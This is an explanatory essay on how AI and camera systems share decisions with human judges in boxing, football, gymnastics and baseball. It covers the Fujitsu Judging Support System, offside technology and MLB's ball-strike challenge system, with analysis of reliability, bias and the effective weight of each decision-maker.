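# AI as judge and coach in contests and education: how much people should still decide

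## How human and machine judgments are combined

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help judge and coach people in sport, competitions and schools. Different systems measure the angle of a gymnast's leg, call balls and strikes in baseball, screen contest entries, mark essays, tutor pupils and train players. People usually keep part of the decision, but how large a part varies greatly, and the rules often don't accurately reflect it.

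In September 2025 Terence Crawford and Canelo Alvarez boxed twelve rounds in Las Vegas for the undisputed super-middleweight title. The winner of a round normally gets ten points and the loser nine. According to The Ring, a boxing magazine, all three official judges scored the fight for Crawford, Steve Weisfeld by 116–112 (eight rounds to four) and Tim Cheatham and Max DeLuca by 115–113 (seven to five). The magazine also ran an unofficial "AI fourth judge", which scored the fight a 114–114 draw, according to Bloody Elbow's *‘Might need reprogramming’… Fans react to wild Canelo vs Terence Crawford scorecard* (2025). A draw would have left Alvarez with his titles.

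The machine's draw, which fans mocked, was only one round away from the cards of two of the three judges. It gave each boxer six rounds, while those judges gave Alvarez five. The former heavyweight champion Lennox Lewis, who sat at ringside, differed from them by more, giving Alvarez about three. Punch counts do not settle who won either. In unofficial statistics printed by The Ring, Crawford landed more punches in total (115 to 99), but Alvarez landed more power punches (83 to 70).

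The rules gave the AI card a *decision weight* (how far a score determines the final outcome) of zero. Nobody can justify this rule by pointing to the correct score, because no record of the correct score exists apart from competent judges' assessments of the fight.

### Judging and coaching

Judging decides a result. Coaching changes how someone performs. The same machine can do both, but its errors matter differently in each role.

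A judge's error harms a particular contestant and usually benefits a rival, and when margins are narrow, even a small error can decide who gets a medal. In *AI is coming to Olympic judging*, Standaert (2026) recalls that a review at the Paris Olympics added 0.1 points to the gymnast Jordan Chiles's score, which moved her into the bronze position. The Romanian delegation then objected that her coach had filed the inquiry four seconds too late.

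A coach's error doesn't change a result that day, and the learner can ignore the advice or try again. But the error may recur in every session for months, and no rival has a reason to complain about it. Good advice can also do harm. A pupil who asks a tutoring program for each next step may hand in perfect homework and then fail the exam. This is an example of *over-reliance*, which means using a machine's help where one's own judgment or practice would have given a better result. The test of a coach is therefore what the learner can later do without it, and a score earned with the coach's help may be a poor measure of that.

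The roles of judge and coach affect each other. Standaert cites research on halfpipe snowboarding in which the judging criteria gradually changed the riders' styles. Athletes train for whatever earns points, so a machine that judges them also influences how they train.

### What a camera can settle

In football, a video assistant referee (VAR) is an official who watches the footage in a separate room and can alert the referee on the pitch. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, published by the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, separates factual decisions from subjective ones. Where a player stood, whether the ball was out and where two players touched are factual, and the referee can usually rule on them from what the assistant reports. The intensity of a foul is subjective, so the referee should normally review it on the pitchside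 monitor. Officials may use slow motion to find the point of contact but should judge intensity at normal speed, even though it shows less detail.

A *measured call* is a decision about a physical fact under a fixed rule, such as whether a ball landed out. A *judged quality* needs interpretation, such as how artistic a routine is or how good an argument is. If a defender's boot catches a striker's ankle inside the penalty area, cameras can establish the touch, the place and the moment. The management researcher Tabesh (2026) argues in *The World Cup's VAR fights are a preview* that footage cannot settle whether the touch deserved a penalty. Tabesh also thinks that video review has moved the subjective part of refereeing without removing it. People who once argued about what the referee saw now argue about when the video assistant referee (VAR) may step in and what counts as a "clear and obvious"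 error. The Premier League (2024) wants clearer evidence before a VAR intervenes on a subjective call, "taking into account what football expects", which no instrument measures.

Many decisions involve both factual and subjective judgments. For offside, IFAB treats an attacker's position as a factual matter and whether the attacker interfered with play as a subjective one.

Even the factual half of an offside decision depends on human choices, such as where the arm begins. Under the current law, reproduced in The FA's *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position when even a toe or the tip of the nose is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Arms do not count, and the arm starts level with the bottom of the armpit.

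In April 2026 the Canadian Premier League began testing a different offside rule, known as the "daylight" rule. An attacker is onside under this rule if at least one part of the body that can legitimately score is level with or behind the second-last defender (FIFA, 2026). Sports Illustrated's *How Arsene Wenger's New Offside Rule Changed a Goal* describes the first goal that depended on it, which Alejandro Diaz of Pacific FC scored from a rebound against Halifax Wanderers. He would have been offside under the usual law. Even a perfect tracking system would have given opposite decisions under the two rules from the same measurement of his position.

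Choosing between the two offside rules means judging the sort of game each one produces, which better cameras cannot do. The trial supplied some evidence on this. VnExpress' *Đề xuất luật việt vị mới của Wenger* (2026), drawing on the British newspaper The Times, reported that offside calls fell by 54% over 108 matches, mainly because defences dropped back, with most teams defending one to three metres deeper than in the season before. Goals rose only slightly, and 13 of them came from players who would have been offside under the current law. The new rule's backers had wanted more attacking football. According to the same report, IFAB's advisers will recommend against the rule.

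### Reliability, validity and bias

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent scoring of the same performance gives the same result. For example, five scorecards for the first ten rounds of the Crawford fight gave three different scores. Two official judges had the boxers level and the third had Crawford ahead 96–94, while Heavy.com's *Canelo vs. Crawford* reported that its own card and an ESPN scorer's were both 98–92.

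*Validity* is how well a score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. An essay marker that awards one point for every fifty words would give a rambling 500-word essay ten points and a sharp 300-word essay six, every time. Its scores would be perfectly consistent, but they would not be valid if the essay was meant to test argument. A human examiner who rewards neat handwriting makes the same kind of mistake. Close agreement between two markers therefore does not prove that either is right. A machine trained on human marks may agree with people because it reproduces their mistakes.

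*Scoring bias* is a systematic difference in scores between groups that the quality of their work does not explain. If two groups of pupils write equally good essays and a marker gives one group half a point less on average, the marker is biased. A gap in scores is not enough to show bias, because one group might have written worse essays, so anyone who alleges or denies bias needs an independent measure of quality. Standaert warns that a judging system that learned mainly from male performances, or from the dominant style, may penalise certain body types. Such a system could be very reliable, making the same unfair deduction every time.

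### Five arrangements

A machine can enter a decision in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who sees what | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The machine | The human judge sees the performance and the machine's output before deciding | The human judge |
| Both scores count | Human and machine, separately | Each scores the performance without the other's score | A formula that people fixed beforehand |
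| The machine checks the human | The human judge | The machine compares the performance with the human's decision; the judge hears of a suspected error | The human judge, or a second one |
| A contestant appeals to the machine | The human judge | The contestant sees the human's decision; the machine's finding comes out only on appeal | The machine on appealed calls, the human on the rest |
| The machine decides alone | The machine | No human judge need see the performance | The machine |

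The order of the human and machine judgments matters because it determines what the human judge knows when deciding. A judge who sees the machine's score first may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*.

In football, the human decides first. Under IFAB's protocol, the referee must decide as if there were no video assistant referee (VAR), and may not give "no decision" and wait for the video. IFAB says it is worried that referees would otherwise become indecisive, reviews would multiply, and a technical failure would seriously disrupt the match. The VAR then checks every goal, penalty and straight red card, and normally stays silent unless there is a probable clear and obvious error. The VAR can only recommend a review, and the referee makes the final decision. The checker in this arrangement is a person rather than a machine, though technology does a growing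 part of the work. IFAB's *Law changes 26/27* allows competitions to use semi-automated offside systems to help referees make or change decisions.

When human and machine scores both count, organisers need a way to handle disagreements. One option is *adjudication*, in which another judge reviews a case if the first scores disagree or the machine's confidence is low. Without it, the scoring formula may average a sound score with a bad one, and nobody reviews the performance.

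In a *challenge system*, one judge decides and a contestant may appeal to another judge a limited number of times. The Canadian league ran something close to this alongside its offside trial. Each coach had two cards per match and could hand one over to have the same referee review a call on a monitor. The fourth official checked every goal, but the league relied on the coaches to notice other mistakes. DAZN, a sports broadcaster, has proposed a version for boxing in which a fighter's corner could call for AI judging. Because appeals are limited in any such system, contestants save them for calls that matter, and other errors go uncorrected.

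A *sole marker* is any person or system whose mark stands without anyone else judging the work. Even when a machine is the sole marker, people chose its rule, its training data and, as Tabesh points out, the error rate they were willing to accept.

Organisers can also have a machine score alongside the judges without counting its scores. At the 2025 X Games, an AI system scored snowboarders from video while human judges awarded the medals. This seems a sensible way to test a machine, but according to Standaert, nobody has published how closely the AI's scores matched the judges'.

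### Weight on paper and in practice

*Nominal weight* is the share of the decision that the rules assign to the human or the machine, such as 50% of a total score. *Effective weight* is how much the human or the machine actually changes outcomes. The difference is familiar to examiners. *The achieved weights of examination components*, published by the English exam board AQA, notes that the parts of an exam rarely contribute equally to the final result, and the University of Illinois' *Weighting & Combining Grading Components* tells instructors to make sure they actually apply the weights they want. Suppose a project and a written paper each count for half the total. If teachers give every project between 44 and 46 out of 50, while marks on the paper run from 10 to 48, the paper determines nearly the whole ranking. Likewise, a human score that hardly varies would have little effect on the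 ranking when combined with a machine score that varies widely.

A reviewer who must sign off every machine score and may change any of them has formal authority over every result. If the reviewer approves them all, however, their effective weight is zero, because the results would be the same without them. The reviewer may still be careful, since a careful reviewer would also approve every score if the machine made no mistakes. Careful reviewers and those who approve everything automatically act differently only when the machine is wrong, so a fair test of a reviewer must include scores already known to be wrong.

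An adviser's influence can exceed their formal authority. A video assistant referee (VAR) has no power to decide anything, but strongly influences decisions if referees nearly always follow the VAR's recommendations.

### Reasons for people and for machines

Supporters of human judges argue that people understand context. Critics of the X Games trial doubted that an AI system could properly judge a trick it had never seen, and new tricks are what crowds and human judges tend to prize. People can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it and hear an appeal. These arguments are plausible, but they assume that the person looks at the performance and is willing to change the result. A reviewer who approves every score gives the contestant little more than someone to hold responsible.

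Another reason, unrelated to accuracy, is that contestants may value being judged by people and may accept a loss from them more readily. IFAB's protocol partly allows for this by letting a referee walk to the monitor even for a factual call if doing so will help to "sell" a match-deciding decision. Tabesh cites research in which people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs well overall. If losers do not accept a contest's result, accuracy alone will not solve that problem.

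The arguments for machine judges are consistency, speed, cost and freedom from favouritism. After the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, for example, a judge faced allegations of having favoured one couple in return for support in another event. A machine cannot make such a deal, but it can still be biased by its design or training data. When The Ring's AI judge first appeared, at the fight between Oleksandr Usyk and Tyson Fury in December 2024, its promoters called it "free from bias and human error". SPORTbible reported that it gave Usyk the win by 118–112, a wider margin than any of the three human judges gave, but this difference does not show which score was right.

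Consistency is valuable only if the score is valid, as the word-counting marker shows. Standaert raises a related worry that a machine judging gymnastics may deduct points for a deviation of a few degrees that no human eye would catch. Speed and cost depend on how people and machines share the work. A machine that decides alone can be quick, but IFAB sets no time limit on video reviews, and some in Canada took more than seven minutes. A machine used alongside a full panel is an added expense. Standaert also suggests that if machines displace elite judges, the training of judges at lower levels may eventually change as well. A sport would need those lower-level judges if it ever wanted to return to human panels.

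## Gymnastics: an AI system that advises the judges

Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, and World Gymnastics, the sport's international federation, have been developing the Judging Support System since 2017. The federation was formerly the International Gymnastics Federation, and many of its documents still carry the initials FIG. The system works out the position of a gymnast's body from camera images, measures angles and proposes which element the gymnast performed. According to World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)*, it "does not make official judging decisions". But after the world championships in Rotterdam in October 2026, critics suspected that some gymnasts had lost points because of the system that judges had been giving them earlier in the year.

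### How a routine gets its score

Officials add a difficulty score (D-score) and an execution score (E-score). The D-score starts at zero. Judges identify each element and look up its value in the Code of Points, the sport's rule book, where an A element is worth 0.1, a B element 0.2 and so on. In women's gymnastics, the eight most valuable elements normally count. Gymnasts can also earn up to 2.0 points for including required kinds of element, and a bonus for connecting difficult ones. The E-score starts at 10, and a separate panel takes off 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for small, medium and large faults, and 1.0 for a fall. A routine with a difficulty of 5.8 and 2.1 points of execution faults scores 13.7, before any penalty for stepping off the floor area or running over time.

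On beam and floor, the execution judges enter artistry deductions separately, but these come off the E-score because artistry has no score of its own. The deductions are small. The form in FIG's *Exercise Recording Sheets* allows 0.1 or 0.2 for poor posture and 0.1 for movements of insufficient amplitude.

A vault is a single element with a single value, and in a vault final each gymnast's score is the average of two vaults. A vault's value can depend on the shape of the body in the air. World Gymnastics' *WAG Help Desk* (2026), a guide to the women's rules, requires a gymnast to stay stretched for most of an untwisted salto (a somersault in the air). Otherwise the judges must treat it as piked (bent at the hips). In FIG's *2025-2028 Code of Points* (2023), a handspring vault with a stretched forward salto is worth 4.40 and the piked version 3.80. The 0.6 difference is more than the deduction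 for a large execution fault.

### Inquiries and the Jordan Chiles case

A coach who thinks the judges have scored a routine too low can file an inquiry. Coaches may question the D-score, time and line penalties, and the vault bonus, but the guide lists no right to question execution or artistry. The Superior Jury, a group of senior officials who oversee the judging panels, reviews the routine and decides.

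An inquiry of this kind moved the American Jordan Chiles into the bronze position in the women's floor final in Paris. The judges first gave her 13.666, behind two Romanians on 13.700. Her coach argued that the judges had undervalued a leap, and the inquiry raised her score to 13.766. The Court of Arbitration for Sport then accepted the Romanian complaint that the inquiry had missed the one-minute deadline, and restored the first score. The International Olympic Committee gave the bronze to Ana Bărbosu of Romania. Chiles appealed, using a recording that her side says shows the inquiry was made in time. In January 2026 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court sent the case back to the arbitrators to consider the recording.

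The medal first moved when an inquiry corrected the value of Chiles's leap. A system that measures rotation might have helped the judges value the leap correctly the first time, and then nobody would have needed an inquiry. The medal moved again after a dispute over when a coach spoke to an official, and the system could not have helped with that.

### Bias among human judges

The case for using AI rests partly on evidence that human judges favour some gymnasts. *International Bias Detected in Judging Gymnastic Competition at the 1984 Olympic Games* (Ansorge and Scheer, 1988) compared judges' scores with those of the rest of their panels. Judges tended to score their own country's gymnasts higher than the other judges did, and those gymnasts' close rivals lower.

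Judges also have biases unrelated to nationality. Coaches usually send out their strongest gymnasts last, so judges expect better routines as a team's turn goes on. In *Expectation Biases in Gymnastics Judging* (1999), Plessner showed judges the same recorded routines either early or late in a team's order, and on some apparatus they gave higher marks to the routines shown late. *A Reputation Bias in Figure Skating Judging* (2004), by Findlay and Ste-Marie, found that judges gave higher technical marks to skaters whose reputation they knew. A judge's own experience can also influence the score, according to research reviewed by Allen, Fenton and Parry in *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*.

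Sports already guard against one partisan judge by dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest. This works poorly when the whole panel knows a gymnast's reputation, because every mark may be too high. The AI system measures joint angles, which don't depend on how famous the gymnast is. This seems to be the best argument for using it, but it applies mainly to execution marks, where a panel has many small deductions to give or withhold. The federation introduced the system to check difficulty instead.

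### From camera images to a named element

In 2023 the system used four cameras on each apparatus and eight on the floor, as the coach and blogger Rick McCharles (2023) reported in *Fujitsu Judging Support System*. First, a deep-learning model, a program that has learned from many example images, finds the joints of the gymnast's body. Because several cameras film the same shoulder or knee from different directions, software can then calculate the joint's position in three dimensions. Doing this for the whole body, moment by moment, produces a moving skeleton.

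The software can calculate angles from the skeleton. To measure how far a gymnast has piked, for example, it can draw one line from the hip to the shoulder (*u*) and another from the hip to the knee (*v*). The angle θ between them follows from cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), where *u* · *v* is the dot product and |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the lines. The angle is 180° when the body is straight and falls as the hips bend. Small errors in locating a joint affect the angle. If the software places the knee two centimetres to one side on a thigh 40 centimetres long, the hip angle is wrong by about three degrees.

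World Gymnastics' *AI Description* explains that the second stage follows programmed rules based on the Code of Points rather than learning from examples. This stage divides a movement into common motions and recognises an element as a particular combination of them. An official can then view the routine from any direction on a screen and call up a height, distance or angle.

On the uneven bars, a circling element that finishes within 10° of a vertical handstand keeps its full value. If it passes through the vertical and finishes 11° away, it can drop by one difficulty letter, worth 0.1, and the execution judges deduct another 0.1. No human judge can reliably see the difference between 10° and 11° on a moving body. World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria* makes the same point and calls the system's measurements of angles and distances "more accurate than the human eye".

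### What the accuracy figure measures

*Gymnastics Judge's Helper*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI of reporting in MIT Technology Review, gives Fujitsu's system an accuracy of 90% on about 2,000 poses and moves. This figure measures how often the system agreed with human judges. Ball-tracking systems in tennis and baseball are easier to test, because the ball has an actual position to check against. When the gymnastics system and a judge disagree about an element, either could be wrong. If the system is more accurate than the eye on close calls, it should disagree with judges on some of them.

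Even so, 90% would be too low for a system that marked routines alone. Suppose the rate applied to each element separately and the disagreements were independent. The system and the judges would then agree on all eight counting elements in only about 43% of routines (0.9⁸). The overall rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements are concentrated on rare elements or on gymnasts with unusual proportions. Body shape was a concern from the start. Before the 2019 world championships, organisers asked to scan competitors' bodies so that the system would measure them accurately, and more than 90% of them agreed, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

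In 2023 officials used the system to decide whether an element deserved its difficulty value, but not to judge execution. It does not assess artistry. In November 2026 McCharles wrote in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* that it still could not analyse curved lines of the body. This could be a serious gap when judges must decide whether a salto is stretched. The women's guide accepts a slight hollow in the chest or a slight arch as stretched, but a skeleton that joins shoulder, hip and knee with straight lines may not distinguish a gently curved body from one that bends at the hips.

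### Antwerp 2023: all ten apparatus, on appeal only

According to Government Technology, the project began in 2015, when Morinari Watanabe, who would soon become the federation's president, joked to a Fujitsu manager about robots taking over judging. Eight years later, at a press conference during the Antwerp world championships, Fujitsu (2023) and the federation showed a slide that read "Joke come true!" By then the system covered all ten apparatus, six for men and four for women.

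Officials used the system for much less than it covered. Donatella Sacchi, president of the women's technical committee, told the press conference that they consulted it only after an appeal and only about difficulty. The federation says officials also use it for blocked scores, which they hold back before publication, for instance because the judges' marks are far apart. Sacchi also looked forward to checking the difficulty judges' work against the system after the competition.

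Officials in Antwerp changed the scores of Mason Stephens and the Croatian Tin Srbić. No public record shows when they consulted the system, so outsiders cannot tell whether they based either change on its measurements or would have reached the same result from ordinary video.

| World championships | Apparatus covered | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart 2019 | 4 (rings, pommel horse, men's and women's vault) | Inquiries and blocked scores |
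| Kitakyushu 2021 | 5 (balance beam added) | Inquiries and blocked scores |
| Liverpool 2022 | 7 (horizontal bar and uneven bars added) | Inquiries and blocked scores |
| Antwerp 2023 | 10 (parallel bars and both floor exercises added) | Inquiries and blocked scores |
| Jakarta 2025 | 10 | As before, plus a trial by supervisors on two apparatus |
| Rotterdam 2026 | 10 | As before, plus supervisors on all ten, according to the federation's plan |

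### Rotterdam 2026: more officials with access

Rotterdam therefore differed from earlier competitions in who could consult the system. Each apparatus has a supervisor, a senior official who oversees its judges. After the trial on two apparatus in Jakarta, World Gymnastics planned to give the system to the supervisors on all ten. Its published timeline does not specify whether supervisors would see the output before or after the judges had entered a difficulty score, or whether the judges themselves would see it. In September 2026 European Gymnastics (2026) advertised a webinar by Sacchi called "Real Time Judging & the Fujitsu Judging Support System", and the title suggests use during the competition.

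Giving supervisors access could change results much more than adding another apparatus. When officials open the system only after an inquiry, coaches choose most of the routines that get checked, and a coach has a reason to file only when their own gymnast's score seems too low. A supervisor can check any routine, so the measurements can also lead to lower scores for routines that would never have come up for review. Rotterdam had 457 gymnasts from 82 federations (McCharles, 2026, *Rotterdam is a terrific Worlds Host*). If supervisors checked only some of their routines, people still decided whom to check, and reputation could again influence that decision.

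The argument after Rotterdam centred on two well-known gymnasts, Ellie Black of Canada and Carlos Yulo of the Philippines, the 2024 Olympic champion on men's vault. In *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position*, McCharles (2026) wrote that both had expected credit for their vaults as they normally performed them. He last edited that post on 21 October, three days before the women's vault final, so it cannot be about Black's vaults in the final. In *Summing-up Apparatus Finals* (2026), he wrote that the women's technical committee had wrongly devalued one of her vaults in the final, and he blamed problems in the Code for the mistake.

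McCharles's *Vault World Champion Rebeca Andrade* (2026) lists Black in fifth with 13.966 and the bronze medallist with 14.166. Scores in the final are the average of two vaults, so a downgrade of more than 0.4 on one of them would account for the gap. McCharles does not name the downgraded vault. If it was a handspring vault that the officials reclassified from stretched to piked, the change took 0.6 off its value and 0.3 off her average. In that case, she would have scored 14.266 with full credit and the same execution marks, enough for silver.

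McCharles acknowledges that the system's role is an assumption, writing that people in Rotterdam "assumed" the software was behind the harsher treatment of stretched and piked positions. This is plausible, because the federation planned for supervisors to see the measurements. But a committee could also have told judges to enforce the rule more strictly, or disagreed with a panel after watching ordinary video. There is even less public evidence in Yulo's case, since McCharles gives neither a score nor an official reason.

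If the federation published the judges' first difficulty score, the system's measurement, the time an official looked at it and the final score, anyone could count how often the system changed a result. That count would show the system's effective weight in the judging. World Gymnastics names transparency as one of the system's three purposes, but describes transparency as giving officials evidence to help them decide. It lists wider data access for national federations among projects still in development.

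According to McCharles, human officials in Rotterdam also failed to notice at the time that Joe Fraser had accidentally left out a minor corner move on floor in the men's all-around final. The rules require a 0.3 deduction, which would have given the bronze to Daniel Marinov. Measuring every salto accurately would not have helped, because the fault was a missing move.

### A stricter standard under the same rule

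Suppose a salto lasts 0.90 seconds and the gymnast is stretched for 0.44 of them. That is 49% of the flight, so the salto counts as piked. But she has to bend to land safely. If the rule ignored the last 0.05 seconds before her feet touch the mat, she would be stretched for 52% of the remaining time, and the salto would count as stretched. A judge watching at normal speed could not tell these cases apart and would probably give her the higher value. A system that measures the flight in hundredths of a second can, but only after someone has decided when the salto begins and ends and how much bend counts as a pike.

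The standard can rise without any change to the wording of the rule. When judges rely on their eyes, gymnasts who fall slightly short often get the benefit of the doubt. The women's guide tells judges to resolve doubts about connections between elements in the gymnast's favour. Finer measurement removes much of this doubt, so fewer of these gymnasts benefit from it. A gymnast who has learned from years of scores what judges accept may then lose 0.6 for a vault she performs exactly as before.

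McCharles calls the downgrades in Rotterdam "unethical and unfair" because some of the same positions had passed only weeks earlier. However, strict measurement rewards a rival who held the stretched position for most of the flight. When judges gave near misses the same value, she gained nothing from the extra effort. World Gymnastics argues that the system helps judges apply the Code in the same way worldwide, but its own timeline shows regular use only at world championships. Elsewhere judges still rely on their eyes, so gymnasts can spend a season under one standard and meet another at the competition that matters most.

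The stricter standard may well be the better one, but the federation should have announced it before the season. FIG's *Newsletter* (2026) carried clarifications of the women's Code to every national federation in February, and new rulings in the women's guide are supposed to appear in green boxes. The federation should announce a change that comes from better measurement in the same way, even though the wording of the Code has not changed. McCharles raises another possibility, changing the share of the flight that a gymnast must spend stretched. The federation could then keep the precise measurements and choose a threshold close to what judges used to accept.

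The federation can fairly reply that it publishes its recognition criteria, which are based on the system's data, so that judges and coaches can see the limits. Sacchi was also due to explain the system in public six weeks before Rotterdam. The federation also says that other execution factors can determine whether a gymnast gets credit for an element. Officials may therefore depart from the measured angle. This answers the charge that a machine decides, but it makes a downgrade harder to explain to the gymnast, because the angle on the screen may not be the reason for it.

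### Scoring without judges

Watanabe wants AI to do much more than advise judges. McCharles (2026) quotes him in *Watanabe* as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." According to NDTV, he presented the technology in 2019 as a matter of justice for gymnasts who may train for 20 years, while officials of the federation and Fujitsu told reporters that they did not plan to replace judges "for now". The federation tested automatic calculation of vault difficulty in Tokyo in 2020. Its website still promises to preserve human judgment in all official decisions, which is hard to reconcile with its president's dream unless the promise covers only the present.

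Hardy Fink, who qualified as an international judge at 21, attended the Rotterdam championships and came away worried about how officials had used the system. McCharles (2026) reported in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* that in November 2026 Fink sent the federation's leaders a paper with a long list of concerns and proposed improvements. He wants to bring the system into line with the federation's goals and values rather than get rid of it. He was still collecting responses in late November.

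McCharles, who supports the experiment, would have computers measure height, distance, alignment and angles, while people judge artistry and appeal to the crowd. The Finnish coach Kim Tanskanen told Government Technology that removing all subjectivity would take away the fun and excitement of the sport. In her argument, judges' differing opinions are part of what people come to see, whether or not the judges are accurate.

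The division is not entirely clean, because the Code already breaks artistry down into faults, some of which a camera could measure. Posture and amplitude, for example, depend partly on angles and distances. If the federation set a minimum arm angle for "sufficient amplitude", a machine could enforce it, and gymnasts would train to reach that angle whether or not it suited the music. A human judge can see that a small movement fits a quiet passage. This is a good reason to leave artistry to people, though it assumes they judge the routine and not the gymnast's reputation.

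Under McCharles's plan, people would directly control only a few tenths of a point on beam and floor, and nothing on vault, but a few tenths can be enough to decide a result. In the Paris floor final, Chiles's revised score was 0.066 points away from those of the two Romanians, less than the smallest artistry deduction a judge can make. Coaches can challenge a difficulty score and ask officials to look again at the leap, but they can't challenge an artistry score, so an unfair deduction there would stand.

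## Baseball and tennis: appeals to a machine and fully automatic calls

In baseball, unlike in gymnastics, outsiders can count how often camera measurements change a decision, because each change appears on the stadium screen within seconds. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system. A human umpire still calls every pitch, but a player who disagrees can appeal to a camera system whose ruling is final. Professional tennis adopted a similar arrangement in 2006, and most of its top events have since replaced their line judges with cameras.

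### How a challenge works

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate must call it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate, or a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give the batter first base, called a walk. With three balls and two strikes, a "full count", the next call of either kind ends the batter's turn.

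After the umpire calls a pitch, the batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately challenge the call by tapping their head. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page on the league's statistics site, managers, coaches and other players may not take part. The screen shows an animation of the pitch and the strike zone, and if the measurement differs from the umpire's call, the call changes. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team that enters an extra inning with none left receives one.

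### How MLB restated the strike zone

The rulebook describes the strike zone by the batter's body and clothing. The ABS zone replaces most of that description with numbers.

| | Rulebook zone | ABS zone |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
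| Width | Home plate | 17 inches, the width of home plate |
| Depth | The whole plate, front to back | A flat plane at the middle of the plate |

For a batter six feet tall, the ABS zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however low the batter crouches. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone. Since a baseball has a radius of about 1.45 inches, its centre can pass that far outside the edge and the pitch can still be a strike.

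MLB needed seven years of trials to settle on these numbers. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) interviewed league executives about the choices. In 2023 the league tried basing the zone on the batter's stance, but its cameras had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, so it went back to using height. It also began with a three-dimensional zone, as the rulebook requires. Players complained about curveballs, which can drop steeply enough to clip the zone over one part of the plate but look nothing like strikes when caught. Umpires had always called most of these pitches balls. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called such a pitch a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". MLB flattened the zone and moved it back from the front of the plate until the system's rulings matched what umpires usually did.

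The league chose the percentages with a different aim, which was to get batters to hit the ball more often, with fewer strikeouts and walks. It tested strike zones with tops between 51% and 56% of the batter's height. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks by a similar amount. The final zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling at the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This seems right for challenged pitches, where its call is final. On all other pitches the umpire's call stands, even if the cameras show it was wrong. Cameras can measure where a curveball went, but people had to decide whether it should count as a strike, as with offside in football.

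### The first season

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, an average of 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The success rate was similar at the All-Star break in July, at 53% of 6,040 challenges (Newsday, 2026), and in the previous year's spring-training trial, at 52% (Newsday, 2025). Catchers were the most successful challengers throughout.

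| Share of challenges that succeeded | Batters | Catchers | Pitchers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring training 2025 | 50% | 56% | 41% | 52% |
| 2026 season to mid-April | 47% | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Full 2026 season | 49% | 59% | 40% | 54% |

The mid-April figures come from CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* and include only 21 challenges by pitchers. Catchers have the best view, from directly behind the plate, while a pitcher is more than 50 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reported that batters succeeded more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more.

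The machine alone decides any call that a player challenges, but players challenge few calls. By mid-April they had challenged 2.6% of all ball and strike calls, and the machine had overturned 54% of those. It therefore reversed 1.4% of all calls, or about one in 71, which is its effective weight if one counts only the calls it changed.

Some reversals matter much more than others. Baseball Savant estimates that the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4 but still reached the playoffs. Analysts usually treat ten runs as worth about one win, so the gap between the best and worst teams by this measure was about three wins in a season of 162 games.

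### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

The success rate of challenges overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players choose which calls to challenge and, like pupils appealing against exam marks, mostly choose ones that look wrong. Front Office Sports (2026) counted eight challenges to calls by the umpire C.B. Bucknor in Cincinnati on the first Saturday of the season, of which players won six, or 75%. An umpire makes about 158 ball and strike calls in an average game, so six known mistakes would be less than 4% of them, plus any mistakes that nobody challenged.

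The success rate also depends on what a player stands to gain. Suppose winning a challenge is worth *G* runs, losing one sets the team back *C* runs because it may need the challenge later, and the player thinks the umpire is wrong with probability *p*. Challenging helps on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If a lost challenge sets the team back 0.1 runs and a successful one gains only 0.1, the player should be at least 50% sure. If a successful one gains 0.7 runs, because it turns a strikeout into a walk with runners on base, a 12.5% chance is enough. Sensible players will therefore lose a larger share of their challenges when they have more to gain.

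Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, up to mid-June, 58.9% of challenges to the first pitch of a batter's turn succeeded, but only 38.3% of those on a full count did. The success rate was 55.1% with the bases empty and 41.3% with them loaded. Umpires may concentrate harder at tense moments, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. More likely, players accept worse odds when a strikeout or a walk depends on the call.

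Players also let many mistakes stand. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike on a full count with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, and his team had both challenges left, but he did not challenge the call and the inning ended. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, batters contested it between 19% and 30% of the time, and the fielding side between 31% and 65%. Teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, so saving challenges for later explains little of this. Players mostly seem not to know that the call was wrong. Even catchers gained, on average, only 40% of the runs available to them from wrong calls, according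 to Baseball Savant's full-season estimate.

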